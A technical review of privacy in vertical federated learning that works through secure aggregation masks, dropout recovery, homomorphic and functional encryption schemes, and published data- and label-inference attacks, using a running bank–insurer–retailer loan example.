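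The lemma assumes truly random masks, but the parties produce theirs with a pseudorandom generator. The 2017 proof accounts for this difference by first replacing the agreed keys with random ones, then replacing the generator's output with random numbers. Anyone who could detect either replacement could also break the key agreement or the generator. The lemma therefore holds even against an attacker with unlimited computing power, but the protocol is secure only if the key agreement and the generator are.

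The masks can also withstand some collusion. If the retailer tells the server its two masks, 80 and 17, the server can remove them from the other messages. That leaves 47 from the bank and 60 from the insurer, which the bank-insurer mask of 45 still protects. The server learns that the two contributions total 7, but not what each one is. This supports Qiu and colleagues' claim that masking survives collusion between the server and feature parties as long as at least two parties do not collude. vFedSec assumes that the server does not collude.

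Masks also hide mistakes and cheating. Bonawitz and colleagues point out that their protocol cannot check whether inputs are well formed, so a participant could send double its real value. If the insurer sent 10 instead of 5, the server would get a total of 1.3 instead of 0.8, with no way to detect the change. The masks do not limit what the finished model reveals either, and Jin and colleagues note that earlier vertical training built on secure aggregation adds no differential privacy.

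A server that tampers with the key exchange is a more serious threat, because it would know the masks if it could pass off its own public keys as the parties' keys. The 2017 protocol therefore requires participants to sign their keys and check the signatures against a trusted registry. Phones have trouble doing this, but three companies under contract with each other could easily compare keys over another channel.

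### When a party drops out

Masks cancel only if every message arrives. If the retailer's connection fails after the parties have agreed on their masks, the server has only 27 and 77, which add up to 104 and wrap to 4. The bank and the insurer actually contributed 7. The other 97 comes from the two masks, 80 and 17, that the retailer's message would have cancelled. Because the leftover mask is random, every total is equally likely, so 4 is not even a rough estimate of 7.

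The bank and the insurer can repair the total by revealing the masks they shared with the retailer, but this exposes the retailer's contribution if its message was only late. The server subtracts 97 and gets 7. If the retailer's message, 4, then arrives, the server can add the same 97 and wrap 101 to 1, which is the retailer's exact contribution. Even an honest-but-curious server could learn it by accident.

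Bonawitz and colleagues solve this with a second mask that each party shares with nobody. Say the bank picks 60, the insurer 12 and the retailer 33. The server now receives 87 from the bank and 89 from the insurer, and the retailer's delayed message is 37. After the masks come off, a party's contribution stays protected because the server may remove one kind of mask for each party but never both:

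- For a party that has answered, it removes the private mask. The pair masks cancel in the sum.
- For a party that has dropped out, it removes the leftover pair masks. The private mask stays in place.

With the retailer missing, the server adds 87 and 89 to get 76 after wrapping. It subtracts the two private masks, 60 and 12, which leaves 4, and then the leftover 97, which leaves 7. If the retailer's 37 arrives late, adding 97 gives 34, which is the retailer's value of 1 plus its private mask of 33. The server doesn't know that mask, so it can't recover the value.

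### Backup shares of the masks

The server needs a way to learn the masks of a party that drops out. Before sending any masked data, each party therefore splits both the seed of its private mask and the private key used to derive its pair masks into shares. It encrypts the shares and sends them to the other parties through the server.

The method is Shamir secret sharing, which Liu, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Privacy-Preserving Aggregation in Federated Learning*, describe as hiding a secret in a polynomial:

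$$f(x) = a_0 + a_1x + \dots + a_{t-1}x^{t-1} \pmod p$$

The secret is $a_0$, the other coefficients are random, and each share is one point on the curve. Any $t$ points determine the polynomial, while $t-1$ points leave every secret equally possible. For $t = 2$ the curve is a straight line. If the retailer's secret is 33, the slope is 20 and $p$ is 101, the bank would hold the point $f(1) = 53$ and the insurer $f(2) = 73$. Together they can calculate the slope, 20, and then the secret, $f(0) = 33$. The bank alone can't work out the secret, because for every possible secret there is a line that passes through its point.

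For each party, the server must ask the survivors for one of the two kinds of share, and honest parties never reveal both. Unlike the earlier smart-meter scheme, the protocol also survives further dropouts during recovery, provided that at least $t$ parties remain.

A server that follows the protocol asks for the right kind of share, but a dishonest one might tell the bank that the retailer has dropped out and the insurer that it has not. To prevent this, the stronger version of the 2017 protocol has the surviving parties sign the list of survivors and check each other's signatures before they reveal any shares.

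The safe threshold depends on what the server might do. The 2016 paper puts it above half of the parties for an honest-but-curious server, two thirds for one that lies about dropouts, and four fifths for one that can also read some participants' memory. These fractions suit thousands of phones better than a handful of companies. With three parties, four fifths rounds up to all three, so the protocol cannot tolerate a single dropout.

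The two-mask design is still in use. In the 2026 EEG system, the server reconstructs either a participant's private-mask seed or its masking key, but not both in the same round. *SoK* (2026), an overview of cryptographic training combined with differential privacy, describes newer schemes that avoid the second mask. In these schemes, the server reconstructs only the sum of the online participants' keys for that round, with help from at least $t$ of them. *Fundamental Limits of Information-Theoretic Secure Aggregation with User Dropouts in Federated Learning* (2026) presents a refinement in which participants send the unmasking messages one after another and stop once the server has enough. The amount they send therefore depends on how many parties actually drop out, not on the worst case.

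Some efficiency gains weaken privacy too much. Zhang and colleagues report a security proof for AHSecAgg, in which the server also reconstructs only a sum of keys. But each party derives all the masks in a message by repeated multiplication, using a single secret number and a public constant. Anyone who knows the true value of one entry can therefore calculate the secret and remove every other mask. If a message contained the insurer's contributions for a batch of customers, someone who knew whether one customer had the diagnosis could find out the same about all the others. Someone who didn't know would have only two possible values to try.

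### What a missing party does to the model

Recovering from a dropout gives the correct sum of only the contributions that arrived. This hardly matters for the phones, because each phone holds a small part of the rows and the average over the others is still a good update. In vertical training, however, a missing party removes a term from every customer's score.

vFedSec fills the gap with zeros when a group is missing. The zeros let the top model run, although they do nothing about leftover masks, which the parties or the server must still deal with. They are also not neutral. In the bank example, 0 is what the insurer sends for a customer without the diagnosis. For that step, the model treats everyone in the batch as free of the diagnosis, and the bank and the retailer adjust their weights to match.

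vFedSec tests dropouts in 30% and 40% of training rounds, with 10% of the parties missing in each affected round. It measures AUC after 30 and 50 rounds and concludes that the method is robust. The test is fairly mild, since only 3% to 4% of all contributions went missing. It gives little evidence of robustness with three companies, where one failure removes a third of that round's contributions and perhaps the most informative column.

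A small group of companies can often wait for a missing member to return. Liu, Guo and colleagues describe federations of organisations as having 2 to 100 participants and relatively few failures, unlike groups of phones, where any phone may drop out at any time. If the companies go ahead without the retailer and repeat the step when it returns, they must not use the same batch with unchanged weights, because the server could subtract the first total, 7, from the second, 8, to get the retailer's contribution.

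### Keeping a late party's columns in the sum

FedVS, by Li and colleagues, avoids the gap. Before training, each party splits its columns into encoded shares and gives one to every other party. In each round it does the same with the weights of its local model. Every party then runs the calculation on all the shares it holds and sends the server one result. Because each result involves everyone's columns, the server can recover the full total even if some parties are late.

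It needs enough results to do so. In the simplest setting, each share is a point on a straight line, one line for the columns and another for the weights. A contribution multiplies the two, which turns the lines into a parabola, and the server needs three points to find a parabola. In general, with $N$ parties, FedVS can tolerate up to

$$N - 2(K + T - 1) - 1$$

late ones. Here $T$ is the number of colluding parties that it withstands, and $K$ is the number of blocks into which each party cuts its rows to save computation. With $K = T = 1$, 16 parties can manage with 13 late and four parties with one late. Three parties cannot afford any, so FedVS would not help the bank, the insurer and the retailer.

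Li and colleagues tested FedVS on one machine, with simulated delays that made half the parties slow. On the image datasets and on data that showed each object in several views, FedVS was more accurate than the alternatives throughout training. On the two tables, of credit card and Parkinson's disease records, ignoring slow parties or using their embeddings whenever they arrived worked better at first, but FedVS overtook both later. Banks and insurers usually work with tables, so the advantage of FedVS for them depends on how long the parties are willing to train.

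The arithmetic on shares also restricts the local models to polynomials. On clothing images split among four parties, polynomial models reached 88.2% to 88.5% accuracy, compared with 88.4% to 88.7% for ordinary multilayer networks and 90.5% to 91.5% for convolutional ones. The loss is therefore small relative to multilayer networks, the kind that suits tabular data.

The privacy trade-off is harder to accept, because FedVS gives partners encoded copies of a party's columns. With masking, the columns never leave the party in any form, and partners who collude with the server can at worst learn its contributions. The FedVS experiments used $T = 1$, which protects against one curious party. If $K$ is also 1, any two parties can combine their points, find the line and read a third party's columns in full. Raising $T$ can prevent this, but each increase of one lowers the number of late parties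 that FedVS can tolerate by two. Li and colleagues' theorem about the server also covers each party's message on its own and does not address what the server could learn from all of them together.

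## What the server still learns from the total

Masks hide each party's contribution, but the server still sees the sum. When thousands of phones train a model together, one person's update is a tiny part of that sum. In vertical training, the server gets a separate sum for each customer, made up of values from only the few companies that hold data about that customer.

### A separate sum for every customer

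*PBM-VFL* quantifies this difference. Its parties add random noise to their embeddings before summing them, which limits what each sum can reveal about one person. With the same noise, the proven limit is looser for column-split training than for row-split training by at least a factor equal to the batch size. The experiments used batches of 100, so each person's guarantee would be at least 100 times weaker.

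Column-split training also loses a benefit of random batches. In row-split training, someone who doesn't know which records went into a batch learns less from the result. In column-split training, the parties have to agree on the records, and in *PBM-VFL* the server knows them too. Training also uses each record many times. In the paper's test on photographs, it ran through the data 600 times, so the server received about 600 sums for each picture.

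Without the retailer, the server in the loan example receives a total of 0.7, with 0.2 from the bank and 0.5 from the insurer. If the server also has the bank's number, it can subtract it from the total to get the insurer's 0.5, which reveals that the customer has the diagnosis. The server could have the bank's number because the bank shared it, or because the bank is the server, which Liu and colleagues treat as the typical arrangement. When one of two parties is the server, masking gives no protection between them.

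Sometimes the server can infer the insurer's value without knowing the bank's. Suppose the bank's contributions always lie between 0 and 0.3. Totals then lie between 0 and 0.3 for customers without the diagnosis and between 0.5 and 0.8 for customers with it, so the server sees two separate clusters, just as it would without masks. If the bank's contributions ran from −1 to 1, the clusters would overlap, and a total of 0.7 could belong to either kind of customer. How well the sum hides the insurer's value therefore depends on how much the other contributions vary.

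### What two published designs give the server

If an outsider runs the server, the bank can't subtract its own number from the total, but the outsider needs the labels to calculate the error. Qiu and colleagues' design gives it the labels, and so does vFedSec, which largely the same team proposed in *Secure Vertical Federated Learning Under Unreliable Connectivity*. The two designs differ in what else the server receives.

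| Item | Qiu and colleagues | vFedSec |
|---|---|---|
| Record IDs | encrypted | encrypted |
| True labels | readable | readable |
| Embeddings | one total per customer, over all parties | one total per customer for each group, over that group and the label party |
| Gradients for local models | a total that only the label party can unmask | a readable total, for groups with several members |
| Weights of local models | the starting weights | the weights of groups with several members |

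Even without record IDs, the labels reveal to the server how many customers in each batch fell behind on their loans. A bank may not want an outside company to know its default rate. Both papers treat the labels as safe because the server can't read the IDs.

Feature parties can also match the labels to names, since each can decrypt the IDs of its own customers. If the insurer tells the server who is in row 17, the server can tell the insurer whether that person defaulted. Qiu and colleagues claim that their design withstands such collusion, which may be true of the masked embeddings but isn't true of the labels.

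The insurer may not need the server's help to learn the labels. Qiu and colleagues write that each party computes its gradient "after receiving the label". Taken literally, this means the feature parties receive the labels along with IDs they can decrypt. The wording may be loose, but for a yes/no label it makes little difference, because the sign of the returned error already reveals the label.

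Hiding the IDs also helps less if the server can work out the data in the row. In the bank test of Qiu and colleagues, the local models together turn 80 encoded columns into 64 totals per customer, using only multiplication by weights and addition. The label party sends the starting weights through the server, and the paper describes encrypting the IDs but not the weights. A server that reads the weights has 64 equations in 80 unknowns for every customer in the first batch.

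That is 16 equations too few for an exact solution by algebra alone. But most of the 80 columns are zeros and ones that encode categories such as job, education and marital status, and each customer has exactly one 1 among the columns for each category. A server that knows the encoding could rule out nearly every incorrect solution. It would then have a customer's age, job, education and account balance along with the label, which may be enough to identify the person. Qiu and colleagues did not run any attacks on their design, so their results don't show how often this would work. The parties could prevent it by encrypting the weights as well.

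### Who may collude with the server

vFedSec assumes in its threat model that the server does not collude, but later claims robustness against collusion between the server and feature parties, in almost the same words as Qiu and colleagues. These statements conflict, and a company choosing a system should rely on the narrower one, that the protection holds only if the server does not collude.

The assumption matters more for vFedSec because the server receives a separate total for each group of parties. The label party adds values to every group's total, but in ordinary vertical training each group has one member, so only the label party's values hide that member's contribution.

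In the loan example, the bank might add 0.15 of its contribution to the insurer's total and 0.05 to the retailer's, so the server would receive 0.65 and 0.15. If the bank revealed the 0.15 it added to the insurer's number, the server could calculate the insurer's 0.5 without the retailer's help. With a single total of 0.8, the bank and the retailer would both have to reveal their numbers. Separate totals let the top model treat each group's columns differently, but adding a fourth or fifth company would not protect the insurer any further.

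Adding more insurers to the group doesn't help either. Each customer is with only one insurer and the others send zeros for that customer, so the total is still one insurer's value plus the bank's.

The same applies to the bank test of Qiu and colleagues. It has five parties, but two pairs of them hold the same columns about different people, so at most three real values go into any one customer's total.

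Both papers also state that masking protects against membership inference, in which an attacker tests whether a particular person was in the training data. Their argument is that a masked message reveals nothing without the mask. That is correct for the messages, but vFedSec's lemma makes an exception for the sum, and neither paper reports a membership attack on the sums or the finished model.

### Totals of gradients

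A gradient summed over a batch no longer refers to one customer, which seems to offer stronger protection. *CAFE* (Jin, Chen and colleagues, 2021) tested this on column-split data. Its attacker is a server that follows the protocol and knows the model's weights and which records are in each batch, but sees only the summed gradients.

The attack works because the server knows which customers are in each batch. If one batch contains customers 1 and 2, another contains 2 and 3, and another contains 1 and 3, the server can work out each customer's share from the three totals, provided the model hasn't changed between batches.

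CAFE recovered up to 800 images that were split among four parties, with batches as large as 100. With batches of 40, its peak signal-to-noise ratio, which rises as a recovered image gets closer to the original, was 31.8 on photographs of objects and animals, 33.2 on a second set of photographs and 43.2 on handwritten digits. Five earlier attacks all scored below 19. Larger batches gave no protection, as the score on the first set rose from 30.8 with batches of 10 to 38.9 with batches of 100. Using 16 parties instead of four gave no consistent protection either, as the score fell on two datasets and rose on the third.

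Most of these tests kept the model fixed, which is the easiest case for the attacker. When training continued during the attack, the score on the first set of photographs fell from 31.2 to 25.2 as the learning rate rose tenfold. In a run on the digits, the attack scored 20.7, but the model reached only 68% accuracy, which is low for an easy dataset. The results are therefore better evidence about the early, slow part of training than about a model that learns well.

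The proposed defence is for each party to replace its true gradients with random numbers sorted into the same order. On the first set of photographs, this cut the score from 28.7 to 7.7, and training went about as well as before. The substitutes still have to stay close enough to the true gradients for the model to learn, and the paper gives no formal limit on what they reveal.

CAFE's main experiments don't include masking, but masking the parties' uploads would not obviously stop the attack, because the attack uses the summed gradient that secure aggregation is designed to deliver. Hiding the record IDs would be a stronger defense, since the server would no longer know which customers were in each batch. vFedSec does this, as do Qiu and colleagues. In FedV, the server matches the records itself, so it would still know which customers were in each batch.

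Fan, Wang and colleagues (2025) report that researchers disagree about how dangerous such attacks are. Some argue that the attacks work only under unrealistic conditions, such as small batches or knowledge of how the clients' data are distributed. CAFE is good evidence against relying on large batches for protection in vertical training. It is weaker evidence about customer tables, because it tested only images. Its proof of exact recovery also requires a network layer with more outputs than training records. CAFE's experiment had 1,024 outputs and 800 images, while Qiu and colleagues used a layer with 64 outputs on bank data with 45,211 rows.

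Customer tables aren't necessarily safer. In the loan example, the insurer's gradient for a batch is the sum of each customer's error multiplied by the diagnosis flag. If a batch has two customers with errors of −0.31 and −0.43, the sum is −0.31 if only the first has the diagnosis, −0.43 if only the second does, −0.74 if both do and 0 if neither does. Anyone who knows the errors can work out both diagnoses from the total. In a batch of 256 customers, many combinations of diagnoses give nearly the same total, but every further batch adds another equation that the diagnoses must satisfy.

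Qiu and colleagues use the label party's mask to hide this total from the server. The label party can remove the mask, and it knows both the errors and the customers' names. Their bank model produces 64 gradient numbers per column for each batch of 256 customers, so one pass through the data gives the label party one equation for every four customers. If the equations are independent, four passes are enough to solve for a partner's column. Feature parties can prevent this by keeping their gradients to themselves.

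### Servers that cheat and masks that repeat

A dishonest server can learn about a participant's data without breaking the masks if it can influence what goes into the sum. The best-known work on this concerns row-split training. *Per-element Secure Aggregation against Data Reconstruction Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) cites research on eluding secure aggregation through "model inconsistency", where the server gives participants different versions of the model. The server can choose the versions so that the sum mostly reflects one participant's data. The paper's own defence controls the release of the summed values element by element.

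Qiu and colleagues say they could extend their design to malicious participants by using a public-key infrastructure, the kind of key registry that Bonawitz and colleagues require, and vFedSec says the same of its own design. Such a registry doesn't check whether the server returns correct gradients. In vertical training the parties use those gradients to update their local models, so a server that sends false ones can influence the totals it receives later. Neither paper tests its design against such a server.

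Zhang, Behnia and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering Attacks and Defenses in Secure Aggregation for Federated Deep Learning*, found a different weakness in MicroSecAgg, a protocol for row-split training. MicroSecAgg saves work by giving each participant one mask for the whole of training. Anyone who holds two masked updates from the same participant can subtract them, and the mask $r$ disappears:

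$$(x_1 + r) - (x_2 + r) = x_1 - x_2$$

The result is the exact change in that participant's update, which other attacks can use to infer training data. The proposed fix is to derive a new mask for each round from the fixed secret and a changing value, such as the round number.

The attacker needs the masked updates themselves, though, and each MicroSecAgg participant sends only a public number raised to the power of its masked update. The public number changes every round. Recovering the masked update from the result means solving the same hard problem that protects Diffie-Hellman keys. The subtraction is therefore weak evidence that a server could break MicroSecAgg from the messages it normally receives.

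### Correcting bias with a protected attribute

A model can treat men and women differently even if gender isn't one of its inputs, because other columns act as substitutes for it. Measuring or correcting this requires the protected attribute, and in vertical training one company may hold that attribute while another holds the labels.

Qi, Lyu and colleagues (2022) address this for column-split data in *FairVFL*. They note that an earlier method tells the server each record's group, which can reveal gender directly. In FairVFL, the parties send their embeddings to a server, which combines them into one representation of each person. The company that holds the gender data then trains a small model to predict gender from that representation, and the main model learns to make this prediction fail.

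The combined representation contains much more than gender, so before sending it, the server compresses it into 32 numbers using a network trained to keep information about gender and discard the rest. In tests, attackers who tried to infer education and family relationship from these numbers did little better than guessing.

On US census records, the F1 score for predicting gender fell from 79.1 to 50.3 out of 100, and the score for age fell from 47.5 to 15.5. F1 penalises both false alarms and missed cases. The model's accuracy at predicting income fell from 81.5% to 76.7%, although its F1 score for income hardly changed. On photographs of celebrities, the F1 score for gender fell from 87.3 to 51.4, and accuracy fell from 91.9% to 90.5%.

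FairVFL protects the companies from each other but not from the server, which the researchers assume is trustworthy. It uses no secure aggregation, and its server needs each party's embeddings separately to compare them. The server also receives gradients from the company that holds gender. Sun and colleagues reported that earlier attacks had inferred labels from such gradients almost perfectly, and here gender is the label. A curious server could therefore probably learn gender, even though the system keeps that data with another company. The researchers suggest adding noise to the gradients but don't do so in their main tests.

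A single fairness score can also help an attacker. In *Towards Privacy-preserving and Fairness-aware Federated Learning Framework* (2025), Bendoukha, Demirag and colleagues studied row-split training in which participants report a fairness score with each update. One such score, the equal opportunity difference, is the gap between two groups in the share of actual positives that the model identifies. If the model approves 80% of the men who would repay a loan and 70% of the women who would, the difference is 0.1.

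The attacker knows this score and can query the trained model. It trains stand-in models with a similar level of bias and uses them to learn how a model responds to people who were in its training data. On the census records, the attack was right 50% of the time when the bias of the stand-ins didn't match the trained model's, and 63% when it did. The paper reports this as an improvement of around 19%, but the increase is 13 percentage points, or 26% in relative terms. This accuracy is too low to identify individuals reliably, but it shows that a statistic about a whole group can reveal something about its members.

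Some fairness methods use these scores to weight participants differently in the average, and the weights also leak information. In a test with two participants weighted 0.9 and 0.1, the finished model behaved almost the same on the second participant's records as on records outside its training data. A server can therefore use the weights to identify whose data is most exposed and concentrate its attacks there. Bendoukha and colleagues propose encrypting both the updates and the fairness scores, so that the server calculates the weights without reading them.

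Secure aggregation is another way to hide the scores. *Privacy-preserving and Fairness-aware Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning*, a EURECOM paper by El Bacha, Akram and colleagues, uses it in a row-split protocol called SaFer-FL. Each participant counts its records in four categories: women and men with a positive or a negative label. The server sees only the totals and uses them to give records from under-represented categories more weight in training.

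The correction worked well in tests. On film ratings from 75 people, the average gap between men and women in true-positive and false-positive rates fell from 0.141 to 0.014, while accuracy fell only from 62.4% to 62.0%. On records of criminal defendants, the gap fell from 0.076 to 0.018, and accuracy from 70.8% to 70.4%.

El Bacha and colleagues' claim that differential privacy covers the entire process is less convincing, because they add noise only to the model updates and the server gets the exact category totals. In the film data, each participant is one person. If the server had the totals for all 75 people and for 74 of them, it could subtract one from the other to learn the missing person's gender and how many films that person rated highly. This would require a second count with a different group, and the protocol counts only once, before training.

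The researchers warn that a curious server could use changes in the totals for membership inference as participants join and leave between rounds. They add noise to the model updates for this reason, but they don't measure the attack. In their experiments everyone took part in every round, so no total changed because someone had joined or left. The protocol also relies on honest participants and on a trusted dealer, which creates the secret keys for everyone, including the server.

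With the strictest noise setting, ε = 1, accuracy on the film ratings was 58.8%. About 58% of the ratings are positive, so always predicting a positive rating would do nearly as well. The fairness gap of 0.042 at that setting is therefore hard to credit to the method, because a model that gives everyone the same answer has no gap.

SaFer-FL doesn't apply directly to vertical training. Each of its participants holds both gender and label for its own records, so it can count the four categories by itself. If an insurer holds gender and a bank holds the labels, neither can count the women who defaulted on its own. They would have to combine the two columns customer by customer before summing, and secure aggregation only computes sums.

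## Aggregation with homomorphic and functional encryption

Secure aggregation computes only sums, but training also needs products, such as the prediction error for a customer multiplied by the diagnosis. Homomorphic and functional encryption both allow such calculations on encrypted numbers. Homomorphic encryption gives the server an encrypted result that someone else must decrypt, while functional encryption lets the server decrypt one chosen result, such as a total, but none of the numbers used to compute it.

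### Who holds the key

In homomorphic encryption, anyone can encrypt with a public key, but only the holder of the matching private key can decrypt. Vertical training often uses the Paillier scheme. If $[v]$ stands for the encrypted form of $v$, the scheme allows two operations:

$$[u]+[v]=[u+v]\qquad\qquad u\cdot[v]=[uv]$$

In the loan example, a server could add [0.2], [0.5] and [0.1] to get [0.8] without reading any of them. In the second operation, $u$ has to be readable. Fully homomorphic encryption can also multiply two encrypted numbers, but this takes much more computation.

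The server can't hold the private key, because it could then decrypt each contribution as well as the total. In *A Study of Secure Algorithms for Vertical Federated Learning*, Wang and Wu (2021) give the key to a third party that helps a bank and a hospital train together. The hospital has the labels. It receives the bank's encrypted columns, computes the encrypted gradient and sends it to the third party, which decrypts it and updates the weights. The key can also decrypt the bank's columns, so the bank's data stays private only if the hospital and the third party don't collude.

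*Efficient and Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning based on Full Homomorphic Encryption* (2024) argues that fully homomorphic encryption removes the need for a third party. One of the participants must then hold the key, and the privacy of the others' data depends on what that participant decrypts. In one algorithm from *Exploring New Frontiers in Vertical Federated Learning* (2026), the first party holds everyone's weights and sends them out encrypted, so the other parties can't read them. The other parties multiply the weights by their columns and return the results, which the first party decrypts one by one. If the bank were the first party, it would know both the insurer's weight, 0.5, and the insurer's contribution, 0.5, and could divide the contribution by the weight to get the diagnosis in the insurer's column.

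Encrypted boosted trees have a milder version of this problem. In *Secure Federated XGBoost with CUDA-accelerated Homomorphic Encryption via NVIDIA FLARE* (2025), the label party encrypts each customer's gradient, the feature parties add up the encrypted gradients within each range of their columns, and the label party decrypts the totals. Because the label party already knows each customer's gradient, it may be able to work out which customers are in a range that contains only a few.

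### Secure forward aggregation

When one of two parties is the server, ordinary masks don't hide the other party's contribution, because the bank can subtract its own 0.2 from the total. In *Secure Forward Aggregation for Vertical Federated Neural Networks*, Cai, Chai and colleagues (2022) address this by keeping the bank from knowing its own contribution. Their design has no separate server, and the label party adds the contributions.

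Before training, the insurer creates a Paillier key pair and a random "weight mask", and sends the bank an encrypted copy of the mask. The bank treats the mask as part of its own weights but cannot read it. Suppose the bank has one column, the customer's value is 2, the bank's readable weight is 0.4 and the weight mask is −0.3. The bank's true weight is then 0.1, and its true contribution is 2 × 0.1 = 0.2.

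1. The bank multiplies 2 by its readable weight to get 0.8, and by the encrypted weight mask to get [−0.6].
2. It picks a random number, say 0.9, subtracts it from the encrypted result and sends [−1.5] to the insurer.
3. The insurer decrypts −1.5, adds its own contribution of 0.5 and returns −1.0.
4. The bank adds 0.8, 0.9 and −1.0 to get 0.7.

The result is the correct total, 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.7. When the bank subtracts the part it knows, 0.8, it gets −0.1, which is the insurer's 0.5 plus a mask it doesn't know, −0.6. Without the random number in the second step, the insurer would decrypt −0.6 and divide it by its weight mask to get the bank's value, 2.

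With more feature parties, the one that holds the key splits its mask into random pieces and gives them to the others. It therefore knows everyone's masks and could collude with the label party to uncover all the other feature parties' contributions.

The protection lets the parties combine their data earlier in the network, which improves accuracy. Cai and colleagues compared six-layer networks split between two parties. Accuracy on three datasets was 86.4%, 79.8% and 72.9% with five local layers and no masks, and 90.9%, 83.9% and 77.4% with one local layer and masks. The latter results were within half a point of a model trained on pooled data. Using one local layer without masks would be dangerous, because an attack on clothing images recovered the private columns with a mean squared error of only 0.055 on a scale from 0 to 1. With masks, the attack's error grew as the attack trained.

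That test used a finished model, but during training the label party sees each customer's total many times, and the weight mask never changes. Suppose the insurer's weight rises from 0.5 to 0.531. After subtracting its own part, the bank is left with −0.069 for this customer instead of −0.1. For an otherwise identical customer without the diagnosis, it is left with −0.6 both times. The bank doesn't need to know the mask to see whose number changed. Cai and colleagues didn't test for this, and it undermines the design in the arrangement they recommend, which has a single local layer.

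The labels are also exposed, because the label party returns the gradients unencrypted. The researchers limit their security analysis to semi-honest parties.

### FedV's two sums

In functional encryption, someone must decide which results the server may read. In the usual set-up, described in *Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning from Partial Decryption Verifiable Threshold Multi-Client Functional Encryption* (2025), a trusted institution holds a master key and derives function keys from it. A function key for the coefficients $(v_1,\dots,v_n)$ lets the server decrypt only the sum $v_1x_1+\dots+v_nx_n$ from the encrypted numbers $x_1,\dots,x_n$.

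FedV, by Xu and colleagues, uses such keys twice in each batch. The server sends each party its current weights, and the party returns its encrypted contributions and encrypted columns.

The first sum runs across columns. The server requests a key from the authority for the coefficients (1, 1, 1) and decrypts each customer's total, which is 0.8 in the loan example. In logistic regression, the server needs the label to calculate the error, so the label party sends the labels unencrypted and the server computes 0.69 − 1 = −0.31. In a linear model, the label party subtracts the label from its own contribution before encrypting, and the server decrypts the error directly.

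The second sum runs across records. The server sends the errors to the authority and gets a key with those errors as coefficients. For a batch of two customers with errors of −0.31 and −0.43, only the first of whom has the diagnosis, the server decrypts

$$(-0.31)\times 1+(-0.43)\times 0=-0.31$$

This is the gradient for the insurer's weight. The server never decrypts the column itself.

If the retailer drops out, the server asks for a key with (1, 1, 0), and nobody has to repair any masks. But a key with (0, 1, 0) would reveal the insurer's 0.5, so the authority checks the coefficients before issuing a key. For the first sum, they must add up to at least a minimum number of parties. For the second, the list must be as long as the batch. This second check is weak as written, because a list with a zero for every customer but one also has the right length, and its key would reveal that customer's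 raw value. A semi-honest server wouldn't ask for such a key, but Xu and colleagues say that the checks also stop a server that does.

After each batch, the server holds all the weights, each customer's error and the gradient for every column, which is enough to work out both diagnoses in this example. The privacy proof relies on the gradient being one equation with several unknowns, which has no single solution for arbitrary numbers but can have one for a column of zeros and ones.

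FedV does keep the server from knowing whose diagnoses these are. The server matches the records before training, but the parties choose each batch using a secret seed from the authority. The server therefore can't tell which rows a batch contains, which makes it hard to combine equations from different batches.

The authority learns the errors too, since it needs them to make the keys. It must never receive the encrypted columns, because it could make a key to decrypt them. Xu and colleagues suggest that a central bank could play this role for banks.

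Newer schemes let the parties make the function keys together. In *EncCluster* (2024), each participant holds part of the key, and each function key works only on the encrypted message it was made for. According to *VFEFL* (2025), removing the authority lets dishonest participants interfere, and later schemes add proofs that each share of a key is correct. FedV can work with keys that the parties make themselves, which would remove the authority, but the server would still see the errors.

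### Calculating the gradient in one step

*Quadratic Functional Encryption for Secure Training in Vertical Federated Learning* (Chen, Modi and colleagues, 2023) describes three leaks in FedV. The server sees each customer's error, and each party sees its own weights. The server can also apply a key from one round to encrypted data from another, which gives it extra equations about the same columns.

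The first two leaks have the same cause. FedV's keys can only multiply an encrypted number by a readable one, so the errors must be readable before the server can multiply them by the columns, and the parties must know their weights to calculate their contributions. Written out for column $p$ of a linear model with $S$ records, the gradient is

$$g_p=-\frac{2}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S}\Big(y_s\,x_{s,p}-\sum_f w_f\,x_{s,f}\,x_{s,p}\Big)$$

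Each term of the gradient is a product of two private numbers, with a coefficient that depends only on the weights, which the server has. Quadratic functional encryption supports keys that decrypt to sums of such products. The parties encrypt their columns and labels, and the server decrypts the gradient directly, without first obtaining the errors. To prevent the third leak, the authority sets up new keys for every batch, so an old key decrypts later batches to nonsense. FedV could also change keys this way.

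The table compares what everyone learns in FedV and in the new scheme, called SFedV.

| Information | FedV | SFedV |
|---|---|---|
| Each customer's error | server and authority | nobody |
| Labels in logistic regression | server | only the label party |
| A party's own weights | that party and the server | server and authority |
| Gradient for each column, over a batch | server | server |

In SFedV, the authority learns the weights because the server builds the coefficients from them. The server still gets the exact gradient for every batch, so Chen and colleagues' description of the protocol as leak-free is too strong. CAFE, the attack on summed gradients, needs only those gradients, the weights and the list of records in each batch.

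Logistic regression also becomes less exact, because the sigmoid isn't a sum of products. SFedV approximates the error as $z/4+1/2-y$, where $z$ is the total and $y$ the label. For the loan customer this gives −0.30 instead of −0.31. For a customer with a total of 4 who did fall behind, it gives 0.5 instead of −0.02, which would move the weights in the wrong direction. FedV avoids this approximation by letting the server see the labels.

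Chen and colleagues count one encryption per party per batch, compared with one for every value in FedV, but they report no running times. Each of their keys needs a coefficient for every pair of encrypted numbers. For a batch of 256 customers with 80 columns, that is about 430 million coefficients, nearly all zero.

### Labels from encrypted training

Labels can leak through the sign of each customer's error. Encrypting the errors and letting each feature party learn only its own gradient, summed or averaged over a batch, hides the individual signs but isn't enough to protect the labels, as Liu, Zou and colleagues (2021) showed in *Batch Label Inference and Replacement Attacks in Black-Boxed Vertical Federated Learning*.

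The attacker is a single feature party that follows the protocol. It knows its own columns, local model and averaged gradients. It has no labelled examples, and all messages about individual records are encrypted. A third party holds the key and decrypts only the gradients, which each party masks before decryption.

For a linear local model, the gradient for column $j$ over a batch of $B$ customers is proportional to

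$$g_j=\sum_{i=1}^{B}e_i\,x_{i,j}$$

where $e_i$ is customer $i$'s error. A label party knows the errors and can solve for a partner's column. A feature party knows its own columns and can solve for the errors. Each column gives one equation. If the batch has no more customers than there are independent equations, the feature party can solve for every error, and the signs reveal the labels. In a neural network, the outputs that feed the last local layer take the place of the columns.

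The attack also worked on much larger batches. The researchers split photographs in half between two parties and measured how many labels the attacker recovered.

| Batch size | 10 classes (CIFAR-10) | 100 classes (CIFAR-100) |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 97.7% | 99.9% |
| 512 | 93.4% | 96.9% |
| 2,048 | 89.3% | 92.2% |

Random guessing would be right 10% and 1% of the time. An older type of attack, which uses 12 labelled examples per class, reached at most 74.8% and 33.5% accuracy.

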